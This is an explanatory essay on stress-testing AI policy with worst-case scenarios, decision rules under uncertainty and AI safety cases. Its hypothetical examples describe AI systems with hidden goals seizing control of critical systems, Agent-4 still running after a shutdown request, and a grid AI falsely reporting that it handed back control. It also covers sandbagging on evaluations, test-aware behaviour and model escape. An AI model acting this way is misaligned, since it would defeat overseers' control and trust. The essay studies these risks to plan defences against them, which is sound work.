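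Another reader objected to the question itself, arguing that leaders such as Donald Trump often act from ego or on a whim. The authors accept that actors do not always follow their interests, but want the writer to give a reason when they don't. That rule is reasonable for a first draft, but a tester should then write a second in which somebody behaves foolishly.

Scenario scrutiny is more lenient than the bank tests. A supervisor picks one bad recession that every bank has to survive, while someone proposing a policy needs to find only one plausible world where it works. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this and compares the story to a builder's blueprint. A client can safely reject a bid that lacks a blueprint but shouldn't hire a builder just for having one. The same person also tends to write both the policy and the story, and the British reverse stress tests have the same weakness.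 The project recommends outside reviewers and several stories with different starting points, since a writer can become too attached to one.

### Scenarios that make no prediction

The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (Government Office for Science, 2026) describes five futures without giving odds for any of them, which avoids the argument about dates. They range from "Slow Burn", where progress slows and most harms stay contained, to "Take-Off", where AI systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. In that scenario, the United States controls access to the systems, China is close behind, and both neglect safety. The AIs have hidden goals that they picked up in training, and they have gained significant control over critical systems.

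The office first built such a set of scenarios in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. It chose five uncertainties, such as how capable AI would be and who would have access to it, and gave each a high and a low extreme, which made 32 combinations. The team removed those that contradicted themselves, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The 2026 set has all-new stories and adds a sixth uncertainty, the loss of jobs to AI.

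The office deliberately left British government policy out of every scenario. This makes them much more useful for testing, because an official can add a policy and see what changes. If the scenarios already included a successful British response, the official would be testing a plan against a problem that was already solved.

Even so, some of the document's key findings are forecasts, such as that AI will continue to become more capable and that a few companies will probably still dominate the market in 2030. Its most extreme scenario, Take-Off, also looks less extreme than it did in June. In Take-Off, AI overtakes the experts from 2029, but Lifland and colleagues now give roughly even odds of this happening before 2028. They may well be wrong, but a severe scenario should not be slower than what some serious forecasters expect. An official can correct for this by moving the scenario's events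 two years earlier and checking whether her plan still works.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, built the scenarios in *Advanced AI possible futures* on two questions: whether AI research by AI leads to rapid progress or progress levels off, and whether one dominant actor or several competitors control the most advanced systems. Each of the five core scenarios can end in two ways. Someone testing a plan can look for the decision that separates the two endings and ask whether the plan would push events towards the better one.

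The Centre for Future Generations consulted an independent group of experts and spoke informally with other scenario writers, including the *AI 2027* team. This contact probably improved the scenarios, but it also means the writers may share blind spots, so planners should not treat agreement between scenario sets as independent confirmation. The OECD has published four more scenarios in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*.

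Barak's essay comes closest to a reverse stress test. He assumes that the arrival of AGI has gone very badly for America or for humanity by about 2030, and asks how it happened. People might have used AI for a catastrophic attack, or lost control of it. A few people might have seized power with its help, or authoritarian countries might have overtaken the democracies. If things do go badly, however, he guesses it will be a "hot mess" of many smaller failures with no single cause.

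He sketches one such story, in which people blame AI for job losses and turn against it, so companies build fewer data centres and save their scarce computing power for the richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The US government panics and bars new models from general release, so only the laboratories and the security services have the best AI. China starts a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

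Many people would recommend the government's ban in this story after such an attack. It might well prevent another one, but here it also helps start an arms race. Barak calls this a trade-off between control and distribution, because restricting access to AI reduces some dangers but concentrates power in ways that increase others. A planner who tested the ban only against terrorism would approve it. Barak works for a company that sells access to its models, so his preference for wide access is unsurprising, but anyone can test the ban against both dangers without sharing that preference.

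### What makes a scenario testable

All these stories can make a reader think, but a scenario for testing a plan needs more, mainly five features. It should name the actors, because a plan depends on particular people doing things, and "the authorities" doesn't identify who they are. It needs a trigger, an event that prompts those people to start. It needs a timescale to compare with the time the plan takes. It should have decision points, where somebody could choose differently and change the result. It also needs an observable failure, so that two people who watch the same exercise will agree on whether the plan worked.

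The table applies these criteria to the Agent-4 episode in *AI 2027*, the published summary of Take-Off and Barak's sketch.

| Scenario | Named actors | Trigger | Timescale | Decision points | Observable failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, Agent-4 episode | OpenBrain, DeepCent and their governments | OpenBrain doubts that Agent-4 is aligned | DeepCent is two months behind | Keep using Agent-4 or shut it down | Only a very late one: people have lost control |
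| Take-Off, summary | The US and China, but no company or agency | None | From 2029 | None for Britain, by design | AI controls critical systems, but nobody in the story notices |
| Barak's "hot mess" | The US government, China, terrorists | An attack using AI | None | Whether to bar new models; whether to strike first | One side strikes first |

The detail that made *AI 2027* a risky forecast also makes it the best stress test. Its weakness is that it ends with people losing control of the world, when it is too late to stop and fix the plan. A company could instead test its plan against an earlier failure, such as Agent-4 still running a week after the safety team asked for a shutdown.

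Take-Off does worst as a test of plans, mostly because the Government Office for Science wrote it for every department at once. It encourages officials to develop narrower stories for their own areas. An energy official might write one in which engineers at the electricity grid operator tell its AI scheduling system to hand back control at 11 one morning in 2029. The system reports that it has done so, but keeps sending instructions to power stations. Demand will peak at five that afternoon. Managers can cut the system off and risk a blackout, or leave it running while they try to reach the supplier in California. The department's plan fails if the engineers still can't set a power station's output by hand at five.

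That story has all five features and would take an afternoon to write. It could still be too mild, like the test Dexia passed, so someone other than the grid company should decide how severe to make it.

### When the date passes

*AI 2027* reached millions of readers, including US vice president JD Vance, and many remember it chiefly for the year in its title. In the winter after publication, the authors released a new model with later dates, and the Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian and other outlets had implied the authors were once confident about 2027. Several outlets had also compared the authors' old most likely year with a new median.

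A forecaster's most likely year for AGI and her median year can be years apart. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, with the rest spread thinly over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2030, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. A journalist who quotes the first figure in April and the second in December will report a three-year delay even though her forecast hasn't changed.

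The journalists still had a point. Kokotajlo's median had moved, and the authors had put a year in the title and asked readers to judge them on their predictions. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, they kept the story centred on 2027 after his median had slipped to 2028, partly because 2027 was still his most likely year and partly because changing it would have been "annoying".

If 2027 ends without superintelligence, the findings from testing plans against *AI 2027* would still hold. A liability law would be no more use against Agent-4 than it was before, and two governments that wanted to pause would still need a way to check on each other. Many people will conclude that the scenario was wrong, and as a forecast it will have missed its most likely year. But an official who drops the findings for that reason is making the same mistake as a dam owner who cancels new warning sirens because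 the dam did not fail this year.

A scenario's date matters to a test only because it affects whether the plan will be ready. If the technology for checking a pause takes three years to build and work begins now, a plan that relies on it fails in a 2027 crisis but may succeed in a 2031 one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, argues that a plan is bad if it assumes there is more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes that everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback. Testers can check for both problems by running the same scenario at several dates. They can also count days from the trigger, starting at day 1, and leave the year out of the title.

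## How can a decision rest on a scenario whose probability is unknown?

If a stress test exposes a gap in a plan, someone has to decide whether closing it is worth the money. People usually compare the cost with the damage multiplied by its probability, but extreme AI scenarios have no agreed probability. Decision theorists have rules for choosing without a probability, but different rules can lead to different decisions from the same figures.

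Suppose a government can ask a company with a powerful new model for minimal safeguards, require several layers of safeguards, or halt the model's deployment. The table gives invented losses to the country, in billions of dollars. Halting deployment costs $30 billion in lost benefits whatever happens, and $10 billion more in the extreme scenario because thieves have already copied the model.

| Option | Mild | Severe | Extreme | Worst loss | Largest regret |
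|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal safeguards | 0 | 20 | 200 | 200 | 160 |
| Layered safeguards | 2 | 8 | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Halting deployment | 30 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 30 |

### Four rules for one table

Expected loss is the average loss across scenarios, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the severe scenario has a 4% chance and the extreme one 0.5%. Minimal safeguards then have an expected loss of 0.04 × 20 + 0.005 × 200, or $1.8 billion, which is lower than the $2.5 billion for layered safeguards and the $30 billion for halting. If the extreme scenario has a 2% chance instead, the expected loss is $4.8 billion for minimal safeguards and $3.4 billion for layered ones. Layered safeguards have the lower expected loss once the probability of the extreme scenario exceeds about 1%.

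The minimax rule chooses the option whose worst loss is smallest, so it requires no probabilities. Here that option is halting, with a worst loss of $40 billion. The statistician Abraham Wald studied this rule, and Leonard Savage objected in a 1951 review of Wald's book that looking only at the worst case was too pessimistic.

Savage's alternative was minimax regret. The regret of an option is the difference between its loss and the loss from the best option in the same scenario. In the extreme scenario, halting is the best option, with a loss of $40 billion, so minimal safeguards have a regret of $160 billion and layered safeguards $20 billion. In the mild scenario, halting has a regret of $30 billion because the government gave up that much unnecessarily. Layered safeguards have the smallest maximum regret, $20 billion, so they are the minimax regret choice.

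Climate economists use both rules. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, a 2025 review of climate-economy models, describes the worst-case rule as often too conservative and minimax regret as less so. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applied minimax regret across 100 versions of such models and still found that it favoured faster cuts in emissions.

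Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means settling for an option that is good enough. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, recommend robust satisficing, which means choosing the option that gives an acceptable outcome under the widest set of circumstances. If the government can live with a loss of up to $50 billion, only halting is acceptable in all three scenarios. If its limit is $10 billion, layered safeguards are acceptable in two, minimal safeguards in one and halting in none. Because the best option depends on the limit, officials should set it before they see the table, just as bank supervisors should set the pass mark before they see the results.

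Decision theory doesn't settle which rule to use. Dominitz and Manski (2025) note in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that almost all researchers agree on discarding a "dominated" option, meaning one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Paying $1 billion more for the same layered safeguards, for example, would be dominated. None of the three options in the table is dominated, so the government has to choose a rule or, as in a UK pilot, apply several rules to the same matrix and compare the results.

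### The probability at which a safeguard pays

A planner can also work out how likely a disaster would have to be for a safeguard to be worth its cost. This is the break-even probability:

p* = cost ÷ (share of the loss averted × loss)

Suppose a $50 million safeguard would halve a $100 billion loss from a disaster. It would avert $50 billion, so the break-even probability p* is $50 million ÷ $50 billion, or 0.1%. Someone who gives the disaster a 1% chance and someone who gives it a 40% chance should both buy the safeguard, even though they disagree about the forecast.

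The cost and the probability must cover the same period. If the safeguard costs $50 million a year, the scenario needs at least a 0.1% chance of happening each year to justify buying it. Someone who expects a 1% chance over the next 25 years is estimating only about 0.04% a year, and should decline.

The share of the loss averted matters just as much, and it is easy to exaggerate. If the safeguard would avert only 1% of the damage, the break-even probability rises from 0.1% to 5%. A stress test may help a planner estimate this share better even when she can't improve her estimate of the probability.

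A government also cannot use this calculation to justify buying every cheap safeguard. Once the first has halved the loss, a second that halves what remains saves $25 billion, so its break-even probability is 0.2%. That probability doubles with each further safeguard, reaching 51% for the tenth.

People can disagree widely about the extreme scenario's probability and still choose the same policy. With the table's figures and the severe scenario at 4%, layered safeguards have the lowest expected loss if the extreme scenario's probability is between about 1% and 58%. Even someone who thinks the extreme scenario is impossible should choose layered safeguards if she gives the severe one more than a one in seven chance.

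### Finding the futures where a plan fails

Real plans face far more than three scenarios. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, describe Robust Decision Making, a procedure for planning under deep uncertainty. Analysts first list the available actions, the uncertainties outside anyone's control, and the standards by which different people would judge the result. They link these in a computer model, which generates a large and varied set of futures. They then look for a plan that has small regret in most of those futures, whichever standard they apply.

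Next, the analysts use a computer to search for futures in which the plan does badly, then revise the plan and search again. They often end up with a "monitor-and-adapt" plan. They wait until the end to ask how likely the remaining failures would have to be to justify a different plan.

Lempert and colleagues tried this on economic growth and the environment over the 21st century. Their preferred plan, "Safety Valve", set ten-year environmental targets and relaxed them if they proved too expensive. Its regret exceeded 2% in 51 of 2,278 futures, and in those 51 the best alternative was a stricter plan that enforced its targets whatever the cost. They calculated that a government should switch to the stricter plan only if it thought each of the 51 futures was nearly ten times as likely as each of the others, which would give the 51 a combined probability of roughly 18%. This is again a break-even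 probability, but for a group of futures that the analysts had not known about when they started.

The researchers also asked RAND colleagues to suggest surprises that might defeat the plan. The suggestions included a technological leap around 2030 and a generation that lives in virtual worlds and cares about nothing its ancestors valued. Allowing for technological leaps cut the required ratio from nearly ten to about five, which puts the combined probability at around 12%. In the plan's worst future, none of the policies in the model gave a good result. In such a case, the researchers advise looking for new policies, such as public health measures, before accepting the risk.

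For the escaped model on rented computers, a planner could vary how long it takes anyone to notice, how many cloud providers are involved and which countries they are in. She might find that her plan fails only when copies are running in two countries and nobody notices for three days. She could then ask forecasters how likely that combination is.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the suitability of such methods for the most advanced AI systems as "largely untested". The obvious difficulty is that if the analysts haven't thought of a way for the AI system to escape, none of their computer model's thousands of runs will include it. Lempert and colleagues considered their model too simple to support real policy recommendations.

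People can use part of the approach without a computer model. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) points out that organisations that disagree about probabilities can still tell each other what they would do. It proposes a public registry of scenarios in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file their planned responses, what would trigger them and what resources they would commit. Staff at the registry might notice that an AI company expects its cloud provider to switch off an escaped model at once, while the provider plans to wait for a court order.

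### Asking insurers to price the story

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people other than a scenario's inventors estimate its probability. One group would write detailed stories of AI catastrophes, and insurance underwriters, who judge risks for a living, would separately estimate how likely each catastrophe is and how much damage it would do.

Insurers already do part of this for terrorism. The US Treasury asked them to suppose that a car bomb exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning, and that the wind carried radioactive caesium about 10 kilometres to the northeast. The insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. No such attack has ever happened, but the details made it possible to estimate the losses, because an insurer can look up which of its customers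 are in those streets.

Under the proposal, an agency, which could be a public body, a charity or an insurance firm, writes a story and sends it to the underwriters. While assessing it, they also track real incidents and update their estimates of those. The agency combines the estimates of imagined and real events into an overall risk figure, publishes it with the story, and starts another. Decision-makers use the combined results, so no decision depends on a single story.

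If underwriters expect an imagined event once in 500 years and put the damage at $100 billion, it adds $200 million a year to the expected loss. An analyst who counts only past events omits all of it. If she had a one in four chance of thinking of the event anyway, her average underestimate under Carpenter and colleagues' formula would be three quarters of that amount, or $150 million a year.

The division of labour matters because a vivid story can make its writer think the event is likely. An underwriter who had no part in writing it can more easily conclude that the event would be terrible but is almost impossible. The stories are also useful before anyone prices them. In one of the researchers' examples, a terrorist uses a model's help to make a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in 20 New York subway cars. An official reading the story can look for points where someone could have stopped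 him, such as his first request to the model.

The proposal is weakest on probability. The Treasury asked insurers how much they would lose from a bomb in Atlanta, which depends on buildings and policies, but not how likely the bomb was. Underwriters normally check their estimates against claims, and here there may be none for decades. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that imagined losses have no such check, and that writers may keep producing variations on familiar disasters. They also note that a misaligned AI system could read the published stories and choose a method that isn't in them, so some stories might have to stay secret.

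Even so, estimates from several underwriters would be better than a number from the person who wrote the scenario. They would be most useful when they are far from the break-even probability. If a safeguard is worth adopting whenever the scenario's probability is above 0.1%, and the underwriters' estimates range from 2% to 10%, the decision is the same whichever estimate is right.

### When one scenario decides everything

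Minimax uses only the worst figure in each row, so anyone who can add a scenario to the table can control the result. Suppose an official adds a scenario in which a hidden flaw makes both kinds of safeguard useless. The loss is $1,000 billion with either safeguard, but only $40 billion if the government halts deployment. Halting is still the minimax choice, and it now replaces layered safeguards as the minimax regret choice. The official doesn't have to show that the flaw has even a one in a million chance of existing. At that probability, it would add only about $1 million to the expected loss from layered safeguards.

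A colleague who dislikes halting can reply with a scenario in which halting lets a hostile country take the lead in AI, at a cost of $2,000 billion. Both rules then reject halting. The decision has changed only because the colleague imagined a worse scenario, and neither official has learned anything about AI. The "one percent doctrine", under which officials treat a 1% chance of catastrophe as a certainty, has much the same weakness.

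This problem comes up in real debates about halting AI development. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers a treaty, based on the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, under which countries would stop work that moves materially closer to superintelligence. According to the paper, the result is human extinction if governments wrongly continue, while if they wrongly stop, they give up economic, military, scientific and medical benefits and may fall behind countries that did not sign.

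Minimax regret is a good way to begin, because both sides have to say how bad it would be if they were wrong. But if extinction counts as worse than any loss of benefits, the rule favours the treaty however unlikely extinction is. The argument is then about whether the extinction scenario belongs in the table, and the rule can't settle that.

Defenders of minimax regret have a partial reply: a scenario that is equally bad whatever the government does can't affect the decision, because every option has zero regret in it. An asteroid that destroys the country under any AI policy therefore has no effect on which policy is chosen. Under plain minimax, the same asteroid would make all the options look equally bad. The reply doesn't help with the hidden flaw, because halting would avert most of that damage.

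Lempert and colleagues accept that minimax regret can be too sensitive to unlikely disasters, and that people can manipulate it by misstating their beliefs. When a plan fails in some future, their procedure is to look for a better plan and then ask how likely that future is, so the failure doesn't automatically decide the matter. Carpenter and colleagues also warn that an imagined end of the world should not by itself lead to the most restrictive policy, and want any such scenario to include humanity's likely best response.

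The officials can ask the same question about the likelihood of the hidden flaw. If the extreme scenario has a 1% chance and the severe one 4%, halting has a lower expected loss than layered safeguards only if the flaw's probability is above about 2.8%. The official who proposed the flaw has to argue that it is at least that likely, and her colleagues can ask for evidence.

### The probabilities hidden in a list of scenarios

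Some critics doubt that planners ever do without probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, ask whether robust satisficing seems reasonable only because people tacitly rely on the probabilities it is meant to avoid. A plan that works in 95 futures out of 100 sounds reassuring mainly because we assume the other five are unlikely.

Leaving the scenarios unweighted doesn't solve this, because the choice of scenarios then determines the weights. Suppose the government treats the three scenarios in the original table as equally important and averages the losses. Layered safeguards have the lowest average loss, at $23 billion. Now suppose an analyst splits the extreme scenario into three versions, involving a virus, a cyberattack and an escaped model, with the same losses in each. The average over five scenarios is $38 billion for layered safeguards and $36 billion for halting,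 so halting now has the lowest average loss. The ranking changed because the extreme case went from a third of the total weight to three fifths, even though the world is no more dangerous than before.

Splitting a scenario doesn't change the minimax choice, but leaving one out can. Without the extreme scenario, the minimax choice is layered safeguards. Dominitz and Manski note that, in general, the best action can vary markedly with the set of possibilities a planner considers, even if she keeps the same options and the same rule. She can err by leaving out real possibilities or by including so many that she ignores what she knows.

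With the severe scenario at 4%, halting deployment minimizes expected loss only if the extreme scenario's probability is above 58%. An official who follows minimax and halts deployment is therefore acting as though she believed the probability was that high, even if she says she has no opinion on it. Sarma and colleagues advise concentrating on scenarios that are "plausible, consequential, and challenging" instead of debating precise probabilities, but calling a scenario plausible is also a judgement of its likelihood.

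The objection is correct, but it matters less than it seems to. Deciding whether a disaster is plausible, or whether its chance is above 0.1%, is much easier than choosing between 3% and 4%. A planner can also use probabilities where she has good ones. The climate researchers averaged over the uncertain numbers within each of their 100 models, but chose not to assign probabilities to the models themselves.

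She can also make the hidden weights easier to see. People who oppose the plan should be able to add scenarios to the list, and she should check whether merging or splitting scenarios changes the answer. Lempert and colleagues want decision-makers to know exactly which futures they have "implicitly classed as unimportant" by choosing a plan. If a plan fails when copies of a model are running in two countries, the minister who approves it should see that weakness stated above the signature line.

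People will still disagree if their estimates fall on opposite sides of the break-even probability. With a break-even probability of 58%, an adviser who gives the extreme scenario a 30% chance would oppose halting deployment, and one who gives it 70% would support it. Rather than spend the next year arguing about the forecast, they might do better to look for a cheaper way to halt, perhaps by exempting hospitals or agreeing in advance which tests would end the halt. If they could cut the cost of halting by $20 billion in every scenario, the break-even probability would fall to 16%, and both would be in favour.

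## How does a worst-case scenario enter a safety case?

A company that wants to release or keep training a powerful model may have to write a safety case to convince its managers or a regulator that the model is safe enough. The safety case shows which disasters the company considered and why it thinks they won't happen.

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how AI companies should use them. Engineers start writing the case when they start designing the system and keep it up to date until the system is decommissioned.

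### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A safety case starts at the top with a broad claim, such as "this model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattack". That claim is too vague to test, so the writer breaks it into narrower claims until evidence, such as a test score, can support each one. The argument is the reasoning that links a claim to the narrower claims or the evidence beneath it.

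A defeater is a reason the argument might fail even though the evidence is accurate. Suppose a company shows that its model failed 50 hacking exercises and concludes that the model can't help hackers. The exercises may have been unlike real attacks, or the testers may have given the model too little time. A careful writer includes both defeaters in the safety case and either answers each one or admits that she can't.

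Worst-case scenarios enter a safety case at three points. The writer needs them to list the hazards, because the case will make no specific claim about a disaster that isn't on the list. She also needs them to set her assumptions, such as how skilled the attacker is, how much he can spend and whether the model is trying to deceive its testers. Finally, she can find defeaters by running a reverse stress test on the argument, in which she supposes that the disaster has happened anyway and asks which of her claims was false.

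### A model that can't help hackers

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) show how a developer could argue that its model is too weak at hacking to do unacceptable harm, even without safeguards. They call this an inability argument.

The template separates conventional cyberattacks from novel ones, then divides conventional attacks by threat actor, method and target. In the main example, someone with little technical skill finds and exploits software flaws to attack critical national infrastructure, such as a power grid. The developer claims that the model can't make this person as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice, a more skilled class of attacker.

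Nobody can safely test that on a real power grid, so the developer uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The developer also needs to know how people of each skill level score without the model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that novices with only internet search solve 5 of 100 exercises and apprentices solve 30. If novices with the model solve 12, the developer can say that the model has not turned novices into apprentices.

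That score means little unless the testers got the model to do its best. They may not have given it a web browser, for example, or extra training on hacking. The model may also have done badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the models of the time could do this.

The table lists some of the template's main claims, with a defeater for each.

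| Claim | Support | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has examined the right attackers, methods and targets | Earlier research and outside experts | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
| The exercises are a good guide to real attacks | Expert opinion and experiments with people of known skill | Commercial pressure leads testers to choose exercises the model is bad at |
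| The testers saw the model's best performance | Records of the testing and an independent review | A hostile state has better training data than the testers |
| The developer can deal with novel attacks | Monitoring, a plan for revising the case and a plan for taking the model offline | Harm comes faster than the monitoring, or the company is reluctant to withdraw its product |

### Making the attacker more dangerous

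Goemans and colleagues advise developers to examine at least the easiest attacks, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. A tester can check this reasoning by keeping the safety case the same and assuming a different attacker.

Suppose the attacker is an intelligence agency. The claim about novices is still true, but the agency's engineers can build software that lets the model work through an attack by itself. If they have stolen a copy of the model, they can also train it on a private collection of unpublished software flaws. The company's testers had no such collection, so it is no longer true that they saw the model's best performance. The template's main remedy is to set the pass mark low enough that a somewhat better performance in the agency's hands would still not be dangerous.

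The template's measure of harm also stops being useful, because the agency is already as skilled as any attacker and the model can't move it into a higher class. The model might instead let the agency attack 500 targets where it used to attack five. Goemans and colleagues say researchers still need to work out how to account for larger or more frequent attacks.

Suppose the attacker is a novice again, but with more money. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of finding a usable flaw, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is 2% for one attempt, 33% for 20 and 98% for 200. Testers who allowed one attempt per exercise would have accurately reported a low score, but the claim that a low score means the model is of little use to an attacker would be false. The company could repair the case by testing the model with as many attempts as a rich attacker could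 afford.

Removing the safeguards makes no difference to an inability argument, which already assumes there aren't any. But the company must have tested a version of the model that doesn't refuse to hack. Otherwise, the low score may be due to refusals rather than inability.

A control argument claims only that a model can't do the harm with its existing safeguards in place, so it fails without them. Companies will need control arguments more as their models improve. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that the company's model Astra might reach the "Critical" capability threshold for cybersecurity. An inability argument for such a model would be hard to write. Someone testing a control argument should remove the safeguards one at a time and check whether the others hold, much as the nuclear operators assumed that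 their emergency measures would fail in turn.

### Putting numbers on the stories

Even a sound inability argument doesn't show how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) finds this gap in most published work on AI risk. Published scenarios tend to cover one field, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and usually leave out some of the steps between the source of the danger and the harm. Published estimates mostly measure what a model can do. A score on hacking exercises, for example, doesn't measure how many criminals want to attack a hospital or how well the hospital has protected itself.

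Researchers tend to write scenarios and make estimates separately, so they often estimate whatever is easy to measure and neglect the step that matters most. Touzet and colleagues want each scenario to run from the initial hazard to the final harm and mark every point where a safeguard could work or fail. They then want an estimate for each step.

A worst-case scenario can enter a safety case through an event tree, which starts with an event and branches at each yes-or-no question that follows. In one example, a company releases a model that can write highly convincing phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords. The questions are whether someone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences miss the attack, and whether the attackers get into critical infrastructure. If the chances of "yes" are 30%, 20% and 10% (invented figures), the chance of the whole sequence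 is 0.6%.

But anyone able to adapt the model is probably also good at avoiding detection. If the defences miss this person's attacks 60% of the time, the chance of the whole sequence triples to 1.8%. Touzet and colleagues think published estimates tend to neglect this kind of dependence between steps.

A fault tree starts from the disaster and works back to the smallest combinations of failures that could cause it. For the model that escapes to rented computers, one combination might be that the limit on outgoing data and the monitoring both fail. Another might be a single stolen password that lets someone switch off both. The stolen password is a defeater if the company's safety case treats the limit and the monitoring as independent protections.

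Since there are few past cases, Touzet and colleagues would get many of the numbers from experts trained in estimating probabilities. Analysts would enter a range for each step, and a computer would draw from those ranges thousands of times to produce a spread of possible results. The analysts would revise the estimates after each new test or incident. The results would go into a safety case as evidence.

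Goemans and colleagues were more wary of numbers and used a qualitative standard, "no unacceptable risk". They thought nobody could yet check a model reliably against a numerical limit, and that a number would make the case look more rigorous than it was. Touzet and colleagues also warn that people give numbers too much weight, so the two groups disagree less than they seem to. An estimate between 0.6% and 1.8% can't show that a model meets a limit of one in a million, but a manager can still compare the estimate with a safeguard's break-even probability and use it to see that she should ask about the defences first.

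All five industries that Touzet and colleagues surveyed, including nuclear power and aviation, combine estimates of this kind with firm guarantees against the worst events. AI developers can't yet give such guarantees, because a model's internal workings come from training rather than an engineer's design.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

A safety case written just before release comes too late if the model escapes during training. After an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI published guidelines on 28 September 2026 for earlier safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It accepts that making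 them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the news site Wallstreetcn, gives the most detailed account of the procedure. The safety case has to explain how OpenAI will keep the model from learning bad behaviour, contain it and monitor it. The training team should also track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour in response. This could include sandbagging, so OpenAI now wants its staff to look for a possibility that seemed remote in 2024.

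Someone from another team then writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the case and independently assessing the risk. The training team has to reply. Suppose the team claims in its case that the model has no route to the internet. The dissenter might assume that the model has found one, work backwards, and discover that a server supplying the model with software can connect to outside machines. The team would then have to close that route or explain why the model couldn't use it.

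The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the training run. If three reviewers worked independently and each had an even chance of spotting a fatal flaw, at least one would spot it seven times out of eight. In practice they will do worse, because they read the same documents and work for a company that wants the model finished.

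If staff later learn something that could undermine the case, such as a new security flaw, they must start a prepared plan for pausing every affected training run. A run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) says executives' performance reviews should cover the safety case and the response to any incident, which would give them a personal reason to care about both.

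OpenAI said in September that it was already applying the guidelines, expected to revise them, and was still working on a formal framework. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards at three stages. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes, or closed test environments. When its own staff use a model, the company tests the model's alignment and closely monitors its behaviour. On public release, it adds protections against misuse and misalignment. These safeguards largely overlap with the technical part of the guidelines.

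All of this comes from OpenAI, and none of it shows how well the dissents and vetoes work. A published dissent with the training team's reply, or a count of how often reviewers had used their vetoes, would be better evidence. The guidelines allow such checks because they give auditors enough access to verify a case and let internal oversight bodies, such as the Safety and Security Committee, see it.

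### Disasters that nobody listed

The most serious objection to safety cases is that they can only address scenarios that somebody has imagined. The cyber template makes room for unimagined attacks by classing every attack as either conventional or novel, but the developer can't test a model's ability to carry out an attack that nobody has thought of. The claim about novel attacks therefore depends on noticing them after release and taking the model offline in time. If the public can download the model, the developer can't take it offline.

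Elsewhere the template assumes without evidence that its lists are complete. One list, for example, gives poor testing and sandbagging as the only important reasons a score might be misleadingly low. Goemans and colleagues describe uncertainty about whether such lists are complete as perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases.

The people who write the case also usually want it to pass. They work for a company that earns nothing from a model it can't release, and they choose the exercises and decide which defeaters to mention. A neat diagram of claims and evidence can make a weak argument look strong. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability argument like the one above, but warns that a case built this way might not be sufficient or sound, even for near-future models.

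A company can partly answer both objections by having outsiders look for flaws in its safety case. Outsiders may think of a different disaster, and they have less reason to want the case to pass. For example, Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's evidence that a training mistake had not made its models harder to monitor. The reviewers mostly agreed with OpenAI. Their agreement is stronger evidence than OpenAI's own confidence, although a review of a company's published analysis can't uncover much that the company left out.

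An employee can see more than an outsider but has more to lose by dissenting. In October 2026 Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to its oversight bodies. Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They also say they had acted within the company's norms, though this is their side of the dispute. Whoever is right about the dismissals, an employee who fears for her job will write a mild dissent.

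The writer can also state how much doubt remains. Goemans and colleagues note that their template treats each claim as true or false, and suggest giving each one a probability instead. Suppose a case needs eight claims to be true and its writer is 98% sure of each. If the claims are independent, she should be about 85% sure of all eight (0.98⁸). The other 15% is the chance that her argument fails, not the chance of a disaster, because the model might be harmless anyway. She should also add a ninth claim, that she has left nothing important out. If she is only 80% sure of that, her confidence in the whole case falls to 68%.

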